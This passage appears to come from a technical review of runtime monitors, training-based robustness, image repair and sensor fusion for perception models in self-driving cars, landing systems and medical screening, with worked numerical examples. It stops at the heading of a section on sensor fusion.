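An ODD monitor often relies on other sensors, such as satellite positioning. Dario and colleagues define OOD monitors as those that use only the input and information about it, while OMS monitors use the model's internal signals or output. Many researchers also call OMS monitors OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues object because an unusual internal signal can come from an unusual input or from the model misinterpreting an ordinary one.

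The three monitors can give different results for the same input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples for a traffic-sign detector in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. A third sign may be well represented in the training data, yet the model may not have learned it. An OMS monitor might catch the resulting error, while the sign would pass the other two monitors' checks.

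Training data can also lie outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in LARD, a collection of runway images from landing approaches, met their flight limits. They removed the other 4,344 before training because a monitor trained on the whole collection would have accepted images like them.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, showed that an input's difference from the training data is a poor indicator of whether the model will get it wrong. They tested a classifier on small photographs and on three artificially brightened versions of them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. A monitor that rejected every image in the least brightened version would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught.

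They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using their knowledge of which test images were unusual. The only classifier errors it missed were on ordinary images. When the unusual images showed unfamiliar kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

In normal use, a perfect OOD detector could catch a much smaller share of the classifier's errors, because ordinary images are far more common. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the strongest brightening. At the accuracies above, the classifier would get 62 of these and 624 of the 9,900 ordinary images wrong. The detector would catch only the 62 errors on brightened images, or 9% of all 686 errors. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch.

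### How one detector of each kind works

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their ODD monitor checks six values. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 kilometres), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees, and its pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. These limits are equivalent to a single score:

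s = max_i |x_i − c_i| / h_i

Here x_i is a measured value, c_i is the middle of its permitted range and h_i is half the range's width. The monitor rejects the image if s is greater than 1. An aircraft 5 degrees to the side has a score of at least 5/4 = 1.25, so the monitor rejects its images even if they are clear. The written ODD also requires clear daylight, but the dataset has no weather information, so an image taken in fog would pass.

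A flight test suggests that such limits are useful. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, flew a drone that searched a landing site for people, represented by mannequins for safety. The ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. The detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51 on 587 images from all flights, compared with 0.96 and 0.87 on the images within the ODD. Several flights deliberately broke the limits, some with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, so the benefit in ordinary operation would probably be smaller.

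For their OOD monitor, Dario and colleagues adapted one that Torens and colleagues had used on the drone. It computes four properties of each image, all between 0 and 1:

- **Brightness:** the average grey value divided by 255
- **Saturation:** the average colour saturation divided by 255
- **Entropy:** −Σ p_i · log₂(p_i) / 8, where p_i is the share of pixels with grey value i (low contrast gives a low value)
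- **Edges:** the share of pixels that reach at least 25 after a filter that responds to sudden changes in brightness

The monitor fits a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and sets limits that cut off the extremes, for example beyond the 1% quantile. It rejects an image if any property is outside its limits.

Torens and colleagues simulated a blurred camera by putting three layers of transparent tape over the drone's lens. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge value never exceeded 0.01, while on normal flights within the operational design domain it never fell below 0.1. Any threshold between these values would have separated all the blurred images from the normal ones, though the test covered only one flight with one kind of blur.

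Separate limits can overlook an unusual combination of ordinary values. Torens and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance D, which takes account of how properties vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of properties, μ is their average in the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two properties have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image in which both are 1.5 standard deviations above average has D = 1.5. A second image, in which one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, has D = 6.7. A cut-off of 3 would reject only the second image, although the individual values in both images are equally far from average.

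The OMS monitor uses a method from *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019). The method runs the training data through the trained network and records the signals in a layer close to the output. For each class, it groups inputs with similar signals and draws a box around each group, from the lowest to the highest value of every signal. The monitor accepts a prediction only if the new input's signals fall inside a box for the predicted class.

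In their example with two signals, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first signal and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The monitor accepts an input with signals of 0.03 and 0.35 and rejects one with 0.20 and 0.35. Engineers can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms, but the monitor then misses more errors. Guérin and colleagues instead built the boxes without the training examples that the network had got wrong, which raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues also leave out these examples.

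### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues trained a small version of the YOLO object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. A predicted box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. The table gives shares of all test images.

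| Monitors | Errors that they rejected (safety gain) | Errors that they accepted (residual hazard) | Correct results that they rejected (availability cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 39% of the correct results. Of every 1,000 images, they accepted 592, of which 105 were errors. The error rate among accepted images was therefore 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 41% of the errors, not far below the monitors' 48%.

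The detector was wrong on 38% of the images that the OMS monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not lower the error rate among accepted images. These figures leave out one reason to use the ODD monitor, which is that nobody has shown that the detector is safe outside its ODD, even if it is often right there.

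A second experiment added five kinds of corruption to the test images at three strengths. The flight data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond to the corruption. The table again gives shares of all images.

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | Errors that the OOD monitor rejected | Correct results that the OOD monitor rejected | Errors that the OMS monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
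| Fog, mild | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% |
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% |

The OOD monitor caught every error under medium defocus blur by rejecting every image. This is sensible if the blur makes most results wrong, but the monitor also rejected nearly all of the 68% of results that were still correct under mild noise. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, yet the monitor rejected only 19.4% of these images, about the same as its 19.1% rejection rate for unaltered images.

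The OMS monitor did poorly on corrupted images, catching only 6% of the errors under strong noise. This is possibly because it examines the signals behind each box the detector reports, so a missed runway may leave it with nothing to examine. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor first to remove obviously unusual images. They accept its high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images should be rare, but conclude that all three monitors still reject too much for safety-critical use.

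### Checking predictions against the shape of a runway

A monitor can also test whether a detector's output is consistent with known facts, much as satellite navigation receivers check their measurements. A receiver needs four satellites to compute its position and correct its clock. With more, it can look for a faulty satellite by checking whether all the measured distances fit a single position, since a fault usually causes a mismatch. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

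Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, apply the idea to runway images in four steps:

1. A neural network predicts the pixel coordinates of the runway's four corners and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate.
2. Software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these corners, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.
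3. From that position, it calculates where the real corners should appear in the image.
4. It compares these locations with the network's predictions.

The test statistic is

T = Σ (r_i / σ_i)²

where r_i is the difference, in pixels, between the predicted and calculated value of coordinate i. Four corners give eight coordinates. The aircraft's position has three unknowns and its orientation another three, which leaves 8 − 6 = 2 spare measurements. If the network's errors follow its stated uncertainties, T has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the probability that it exceeds a threshold t by chance is exp(−t/2). For a false-alarm rate of 1%, t = −2 · ln(0.01) = 9.2.

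If every σ is 1 pixel and every difference is half a pixel, T = 8 × 0.25 = 2, and the system accepts the corners. If every difference is 2 pixels, T = 32, and the system rejects them. The check does not require the aircraft's true position.

Valentin and colleagues tested the method on 1,261 images from LARD. The values of T closely matched the expected distribution. In one image, the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, so they introduced an error of the same size into the other images. The resulting values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check can detect a large error of this kind, but they did not report a detection rate or test smaller errors.

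The check depends on accurate uncertainty estimates. Valentin and colleagues found that the network's standard deviations were about 20% too small. This inflates T by a factor of 1.2² = 1.44 and raises the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 9.2 from 1% to about 4%. Standard deviations that are too large lower T, so the check misses more errors.

A more serious weakness is that the test can miss errors that agree with each other. If all four corners shift in a way that fits another aircraft position, T stays small, so a network that found the corners of an identical parallel runway could pass the test while giving the wrong position. This is a realistic concern, since airports with parallel runways supply about 64% of the images in LARDv2, a newer version of the dataset.

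Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for monitoring a model's internal representation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, break a runway network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to runway edges and markings. Their monitor estimates the probability that the image contains what the network needs:

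p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ β_j · a_j)))

Here a_j is 1 if pattern j is present and 0 otherwise. The constant b cannot be positive and the weights β_j cannot be negative, so the monitor labels an image untrustworthy unless it detects enough useful patterns.

With only 34 of the patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scored a random image with a runway higher than a random image without one 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the result is evidence that the monitor can recognise a missing runway, but not that it can detect a runway obscured by fog or dirt.

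### Choosing a threshold

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if degradation is rare. Suppose 1% of frames are degraded, and a monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of healthy frames. At ten frames a second, a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour, of which 360 are degraded. The monitor catches 342 of these and raises about 713 false alarms, so only 32% of its alarms are true. If just 0.1% of frames were degraded, the share would fall to 5%.

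With 32% of alarms true, there are about two false alarms for each true one, so acting on an alarm is worthwhile if a miss does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. That depends on what the car does after an alarm. A 32% rate may be enough to justify slowing down a little but not an emergency stop.

If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would reduce the chance of a false report to 0.02³, or 8 in a million, which is about one every three and a half hours. The requirement delays each report by at least 0.2 seconds after the first alarm, in which time a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 5.6 metres. It also misses every fault that lasts only two frames, and catches only 0.95³ = 86% of those that last three.

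In practice, errors in successive frames are correlated, because a cause such as a bank of clouds stays in view. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 713 false alarms then form about 71 episodes averaging ten frames each, and 81% of them last at least three frames. The three-in-a-row rule would still give about 58 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore need to test such rules on continuous recordings, because a shuffled set of images hides this effect.

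A monitor that misses a certain kind of blur will probably keep missing it, and an attacker can search for inputs that the monitor accepts, so waiting longer does not help in either case.

Torens and colleagues leave the final decision to a pilot. A warning light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images were outside the operational design domain (ODD) in the last 30 seconds. These indicators let the pilot distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting one. The pilot can also still see the camera image.

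### Rejected images in Thai clinics

Rejecting an input also creates problems for the people who rely on the system. Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, grades photographs of the back of the eye and rejects those it classifies as too poor in quality. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The system rejected many images, and conditions in the clinics affected both its performance and the nurses' work.

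Before the system arrived, a nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an eye specialist. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, so a nurse could be confident about a photograph that the system would not grade.

Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients, 10% of whom need treatment, and the system rejects the images of 20. If those 20 have the same risk as the others, two of them need treatment. Referring all 20 to a specialist causes 18 unnecessary trips, while referring none leaves two patients untreated. A stricter image-quality threshold rejects more images, so it could make the service worse overall even if it improves the system's accuracy on the images it grades.

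Google's system has since performed well in a larger trial. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested it at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme, where it gave results immediately. It found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images. The trial excluded patients if neither eye could be photographed, so these figures do not cover the hardest cases. A commentary on the trial, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more objective decisions about which images are ungradable as one advantage of AI.

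According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, an evaluation of 20,258 screening episodes in England found that software could replace the first human grader at a reasonable cost. People would still assess every case in which the software found disease, and a random 10% of the cases it cleared, to show how often it missed disease.

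## Training for bad data and repairing it

A runtime monitor can reject a bad image, but the car then has less information. Engineers can also try to keep the model useful on bad data. Before deployment, they can train it on corrupted examples. During use, software can repair the raw image before the model receives it, or correct the features, which are the signals the network computes internally from the input. Both kinds of repair add computation while the car is driving, but training does not.

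### Augmentation and consistency losses

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples and keeps their labels. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, makes one corrupted copy of every LiDAR scan, using six corruptions such as missing points, noise and snow. If c(x) is the corrupted copy of an example x with label y, the model f learns by reducing

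L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(c(x)), y)

where ℓ is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Keeping the label can cause a problem. If the corruption removes every point on a parked car, the label still demands a box there, so training rewards a guess.

A consistency loss adds a penalty when the model's predictions for two versions of an image differ. AugMix, a widely used method, mixes several simple alterations into one image and measures the disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two predictions p and q, this is

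JS = ½ Σ p_i · ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i · ln(q_i / m_i), with m = (p + q) / 2

Suppose a network gives a sign a 90% probability of being a stop sign and 10% of being a yield sign in a clean image, but 50% each in fog. Then m is (0.7, 0.3) and the penalty is 0.102. If a training step moves the foggy prediction to 80% and 20%, the penalty falls to 0.010. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled recordings. However, it is zero when the network makes the same wrong prediction on both versions, so the labelled part of the loss is still necessary.

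Simple alterations may not resemble real weather. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used a generator network G that adds realistic snow or rain to small pictures of traffic signs. A list of numbers z controls what the weather looks like, and training looks for the model settings θ that do best against the worst z:

min over θ of the average of [ max over z of ℓ(f_θ(G(x, z)), y) ]

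Finding the worst z exactly would take too long, so the paper compares three shortcuts: a single random z, the worst of ten random ones, and a z reached in ten small steps that each make the image harder. The table gives accuracy at the highest of five severities.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Generator, one random z | 76.1% | 59.2% |
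| Generator, worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| Generator, ten harder steps | 75.8% | 62.8% |

AugMix did worse than no augmentation at all, but Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran it without its consistency loss, so the result counts against its image mixing, not the full method. The generator also had an advantage because it imitated the weather in the test. (Training against an attacker's small pixel changes did not help in rain either, with 54.0%.)

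Training on milder weather sometimes gave better results in severe weather. With the generator limited to severity 2 during training, the ten-step method scored 70.2% in the heaviest rain, 7 points more than after training at severity 5. In snow, it usually scored 2 or 3 points higher after training at severity 5.

### Corruptions that were not in the training data

Nobody can list every kind of damage in advance, so models have to be robust to kinds they weren't trained on. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers partly on computer-generated images repainted in other visual styles, which makes texture a less dependable clue. The repainted images scored worse on a standard quality measure but still improved training. Classifiers trained this way correctly labelled 93.5% of the corrupted images in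 CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, and 50.9% in the harder TinyImageNet-C, the best results so far on both. This is good evidence that training can improve robustness without copying the test corruptions, although these are tiny pictures of single objects and a street scene is much harder.

Robustness to simulated weather may not carry over to real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Networks whose average performance across synthetic corruptions was good also tended to do well in real bad conditions. For individual corruptions, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* found that synthetic and real performance were strongly correlated for snow but only weakly for fog and brightness. A carmaker that trains on simulated fog therefore still needs to test on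 recordings from real fog.

Engineers can copy a camera's defects if they have images from it. Gruber, Seiler and Kaup (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Camera-Specific Image Characteristics using Shallow Discriminators*, trained a CycleGAN to add the camera's blur, noise and compression to clean pictures, without needing labelled images from that camera. They then applied these defects to labelled training images and retrained the perception model. Judging realism on patches of 16 or 34 pixels instead of 70 helped the GAN reproduce fine compression artefacts. For six simulated cameras, the retrained models came close to models trained with the true defects. Each model fits one set of defects, so the process would have to be repeated if the lens got dirtier or the sensor aged.

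Robustness can also cost accuracy on good data, as Uřičář and colleagues found when they trained a network on soiled images.

### Adapting the model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it operates, using unlabelled images. The simplest version re-estimates the statistics in batch normalisation layers. In the earlier fog example, changing the standard deviation σ from 2 to 0.74 let an edge filter detect the car again.

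The quality of the new statistics depends on the images used to compute them, and a moving car may have only one or a few. If the car stops behind a plain white lorry that fills the view and has almost no edges, σ might drop to 0.2. A speck of noise with x = 0.4 would then give y = 0.4/0.2 − 1 = 1, the same signal as a real edge. With the stored σ, it would give 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which becomes zero.

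One remedy is to blend the old and new values:

σ² = (N · σ²_stored + n · σ²_new) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of new images, and N sets how much weight the stored value keeps. With N = 16, the lorry image lowers σ only to 1.94, so the filter does not respond to the noise. But one foggy image lowers σ only to 1.95, so the filter still misses the car. Restoring the edge would take a few dozen foggy images, and the fog may have changed by then.

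Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts the constants γ and β of these layers to make predictions more certain. It does this by reducing their entropy:

H = −Σ p_i · ln(p_i)

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability. Suppose a detector in fog gives a patch of the image a 60% probability of being background and 40% of being a pedestrian, so H = 0.67. A step that changes these to 80% and 20% lowers H to 0.50, but if a pedestrian is there, the prediction has become less accurate. Minimising entropy strengthens whichever class the model already rates most likely, so in fog, which mostly causes missed objects, it can reinforce those misses.

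A confident error is even harder to correct. When the model assigns 99% probability to background, the entropy H is only 0.06, so nothing indicates that the answer is wrong. The same weights process every image, so an adjustment made on one stretch of road also affects the next. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer everywhere, which brings the entropy to zero. MOS, a newer method for LiDAR detectors, keeps earlier versions of the model and combines them as conditions change. The adapted model still differs from the one engineers tested before the car was sold.

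### Recovering information and inventing it

Image repair leaves the model alone and tries to reconstruct what a healthy camera would have recorded. For fog, part of the answer is simple algebra. The formula for a foggy image, I = J · t + A · (1 − t), can be solved for the object's true brightness:

J = (I − A · (1 − t)) / t

At the visibility distance, t is 0.05, so a contrast of 40 brightness levels between a coat and the road shrinks to 2. Dividing by 0.05 restores the 40 levels, but it also raises pixel noise from 2 levels to 40. Farther away, where t is 0.01, the contrast is less than half a level and mostly disappears when the camera rounds to whole numbers.

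Unlike algebraic methods, generative models learn what clean scenes usually look like. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the degraded image. Each step requires a full pass through a neural network, so *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) cuts the number of steps from 1,000 to 10. It then passes the repaired image to a detector.

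Dirt is the clearest example of the limits of recovery because it can block light completely. In *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, Li and Cao (2025) photographed scenes through a clean pane and through an identical pane carrying dirt, muddy water, raindrops or small particles. Removing the dirt is a deblurring problem where some light gets past it, but where none does, the network has to fill in the background from the surroundings. Before cleaning each new image, the network is also trained briefly to reconstruct the dirty version, which helps it handle unfamiliar dirt. This is a safer form of test-time adaptation than minimising entropy because the reconstruction is compared with a real image. However, the dirty image can't show whether the filled-in areas are correct. The glass was 3 to 12 centimetres from the lens, farther away than mud on a car camera usually is.

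Restored content is a hallucination if it looks meaningful, the measurement does not justify it, and the repair method introduced or greatly amplified it. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from ordinary blur, which loses detail without adding any. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) separate hallucinations that contradict the measurement from those that agree with it.

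Suppose a blurred camera records only the average of two neighbouring pixels. If their true values are 100 and 20, it records 60. Software can reject a repair that returns 100 and 100, because those values average to 100. The same check would accept 20 and 100, which average to 60 but put the bright object in the wrong place. Detecting that error requires other evidence, such as a LiDAR scan or an earlier frame.

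Visual inspection is a poor safeguard against false detail in repaired images. Kim and colleagues added realistic false structures to brain scans. In the altered areas, the overlap with the correct tissue regions fell from 0.86 to 0.36, yet two experts could tell the altered scans from ordinary reconstructions only 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Some hallucinated images also scored higher on common quality measures, including SSIM, than slightly blurred but correct ones. These were mostly medical images, but a repair network trained mostly on empty roads could likewise fill a muddy patch with empty road. Runtime monitors should therefore check the raw image, because a repaired one may look normal regardless of what the dirt hid.

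### Whether image repair improves detection

Repairing degraded images often helps a detector trained only on clean ones, but it rarely restores full accuracy. *PhysDNet* (2026) tested a fog-removal network on driving images with simulated fog that reduced visibility to about 50 metres. The network recovered 3.1 percentage points of detection performance, or 55% of the loss caused by the fog, compared with 43% for the best competing method.

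The repair method that produces the best-looking images does not always produce the best detection. In *RainDancer* (2026), a network that removes rain from video had the best image quality scores, but another method gave slightly better detection. *Global Modeling Matters* (2025) found that with two rain-removal methods, the detector reported false objects and missed real ones in real rain. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of fog removal in aerial images, found that the choice of method mattered much less once the detector had been trained on repaired images.

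In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) directly compared repairing foggy images with training on them. They trained three sizes of YOLO11 to find small drones against the sky, using clean images, foggy ones or a mixture, and tested each with and without a fog-removal network called DehazeFormer. Training with foggy images gave the most consistent improvement. Most of the gain came from including some foggy images, and raising their share further made less difference.

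They also followed drones through video and scored the results with

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / true objects

An identity switch occurs when the software mistakes one tracked object for another. The table gives results for one video in the densest of five simulated fogs.

| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Repaired video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (YOLO11n) | Clean | 0.00 | 0.28 |
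| Small (YOLO11n) | Half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Medium (YOLO11s) | Clean | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Medium (YOLO11s) | Half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Large (YOLO11m) | Clean | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Large (YOLO11m) | Half foggy | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The large detector trained on clean images had a MOTA of zero in fog, and repair lowered it to −0.58, which means at least 58 false detections for every 100 objects it should have detected. The medium detector trained with fog lost most of its accuracy after repair, probably because DehazeFormer changed the edges and contrast the detector had learned to use.

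This result comes from one short video, and results varied between videos, but the detection tests show the same general pattern. Both the detectors and DehazeFormer had trained on the same simulated fog used in the test, so real fog would probably reduce the benefit of each. Pouladi and colleagues suggest switching repair on or off according to the visibility. That would require a reliable estimate of visibility and a detector that does well on both repaired and unrepaired images.

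### Correcting features for a frozen detector

A repaired image contains much that a detector does not need, such as the texture of clouds. In *Repair Before You Fuse*, Thai and colleagues instead correct the features just before a camera-LiDAR detector combines them. The detector is frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. The method works as follows:

1. A small network R reads the camera features C and proposes a correction. The detector receives C′ = C + γ · R(C) instead of C.
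2. For the LiDAR, other small networks compute alternative versions B_e of the features B, for example directly from the points. The detector receives B′ = B + γ · Σ w_e · (B_e − B), where the weights w_e can differ from place to place.
3. Every γ starts at zero, so at first the detector behaves exactly as before.
4. Training on clean and corrupted data then adjusts only the added parts, and rewards them for better detections rather than for cleaner-looking features.

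For example, if a LiDAR feature is 2.0, an alternative is 3.0 with a weight of 0.4, and γ is 0.5, the detector receives 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 = 2.2. In use, the method does not require information about what is wrong with the data.

On KITTI, with 20 corruptions at five severities, the repair raised the average score of Focals Conv from 73.7 to 77.0 and left its clean score almost unchanged at 86.0. The largest gains came in snow (34.6 to 54.7), rain (42.0 to 62.2) and fog (45.1 to 60.3). Most of the average gain came from the camera part alone. Even with the repair, the detector lost 36% of its clean score in snow, far more than RoboFusion did. The score for objects blurred by their own movement rose only from 28.2 to 29.2.

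The gain was much smaller with MoME, a detector already designed to tolerate sensor failures. On nuScenes, its average score under 21 corruptions rose from 62.2 to 63.2, but only 11 of the 21 results improved and its clean score fell by half a point. When the LiDAR was completely missing, the score fell from 42.4 to 42.1. As Thai and colleagues acknowledge, the method can make better use of weak evidence but cannot replace missing data.

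The complete repair adds little computing time, increasing the time per frame from 43.5 to 47.0 milliseconds for Focals Conv and from 254.5 to 260.3 milliseconds for MoME. The camera part was trained on 12 families of image corruption at severities 1 to 3, so the tests show that it can handle more severe damage but provide less evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

### Predicting missing features from earlier frames

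When a frame does not arrive, there are no features to correct. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, predict them from the past, also without changing the detector:

1. A memory stores the features of the last six frames from each sensor.
2. If a sensor delivers nothing, a network estimates how the features have changed since the previous frame and adds this change: F̂_t = F_(t−1) + ΔF.
3. Another network estimates the uncertainty σ at each place on the feature map. During training, it reduces ½ · (e²/σ² + ln σ²), where e is the prediction error. The minimum is at σ = |e|, so the network does best when it reports the true size of its errors.
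4. The camera and LiDAR features then supplement each other, with less weight on uncertain places.
5. The detector uses the result, and the prediction goes into the memory in place of the missing frame.

Li and colleagues tested four detectors on nuScenes and removed each sensor's data at random. The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Detector | Nothing missing | 30% missing | 30%, with ModalPatch | 50% missing | 50%, with ModalPatch |
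|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 | 50.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

The losses were independent, so at a loss rate of 50% both sensors were missing in a quarter of frames. Without ModalPatch, the detectors had no sensor data for those frames. Prediction from earlier frames accounted for most of the gain, and the uncertainty estimates added only 1.0 to 1.4 points. The average speed fell from 5.3 to 4.9 frames a second on a powerful graphics card.

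Random losses are usually short. At a loss rate of 30%, the chance that a given sensor misses six particular frames in a row is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. But a LiDAR that loses power stays off, and after six frames ModalPatch's memory of its data contains only predictions based on other predictions. Li and colleagues did not test this kind of outage. ModalPatch also cannot compensate for a detector that depends on one sensor. CMT scored 0.3 with cameras alone even when no camera frames were missing, so there was almost nothing to restore. Finally, the method relies on missing frames being identified, so it would store a frozen or muddy image as if it were good.

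*RESBev* handles degraded images by predicting the bird's-eye-view features from the previous frame and the car's own movement, then adding only the information from the current images that fits the prediction. It still needs the current images because no prediction can anticipate a car that suddenly pulls out. It was trained on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of attack. Under five other corruptions, including snow, darkness and dead cameras, it raised the average score of LSS from 9.2 to 28.8, almost the same as the 29.0 it reached on the corruptions from training. It slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second.

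That is the strongest result here for unfamiliar corruptions, but some of the numbers are hard to explain. With *RESBev*, SimpleBEV scored between 33.7 and 33.8 in fog, snow, darkness, noise and camera failure, compared with 55.9 on clean images. Scores this uniform suggest that the repaired map came mostly from the previous frame. Yet the score for LSS hardly fell after 50 corrupted frames in a row, when no clean frame remained to predict from. BEVFusion with *RESBev* scored slightly higher in fog than in clear conditions. Repeating the test without the current images would show how much the method uses them.

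## Combining sensors when one is corrupted or missing

When a frame is missing, a second sensor can detect a car that has just pulled out, which software cannot predict from earlier frames. Many self-driving cars therefore carry cameras, LiDAR and radar with overlapping views. This redundancy helps only if the software can identify which sensor is wrong, because a faulty sensor can otherwise corrupt the combined data.

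### Weighting measurements by their uncertainty

Inverse-variance weighting is the standard way to combine several measurements x_i of the same quantity. Each measurement gets a weight of 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation σ_i:

x = Σ (x_i / σ_i²) / Σ (1 / σ_i²)

Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead. The LiDAR measures this distance correctly, but low sun has blinded the camera, which estimates 60 metres. If both sensors report a standard deviation of 1 metre, they get equal weight and the result is 50 metres. If the camera reports 10 metres instead, its weight falls from 1 to 0.01 and the result is (40 + 0.6) / 1.01 = 40.2 metres. The camera still estimates 60 metres, so the result improves only because the camera's uncertainty is better estimated.

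The combined standard deviation is 1 / √(Σ 1/σ_i²). With equal weights it is 0.71 metres, so the combined estimate has a lower calculated uncertainty than either sensor alone, even though it is wrong by 10 metres. Comparing the two sensors would reveal a problem, because they differ by 20 metres when the difference should typically be about 1.4, but it would not show which sensor is at fault. A radar measurement of 41 metres would suggest that the camera is at fault, unless the same cause had affected both the LiDAR and the radar.

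Neural networks usually combine features rather than distance estimates. BEVFusion, for example, stacks camera and LiDAR features on one bird's-eye-view map and processes them with filters whose weights stay fixed after training. If the LiDAR fails, these filters receive an input unlike anything in their training data. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* reports that BEVFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 0.0 without LiDAR, although all six cameras still worked.

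### When a second sensor makes the result worse

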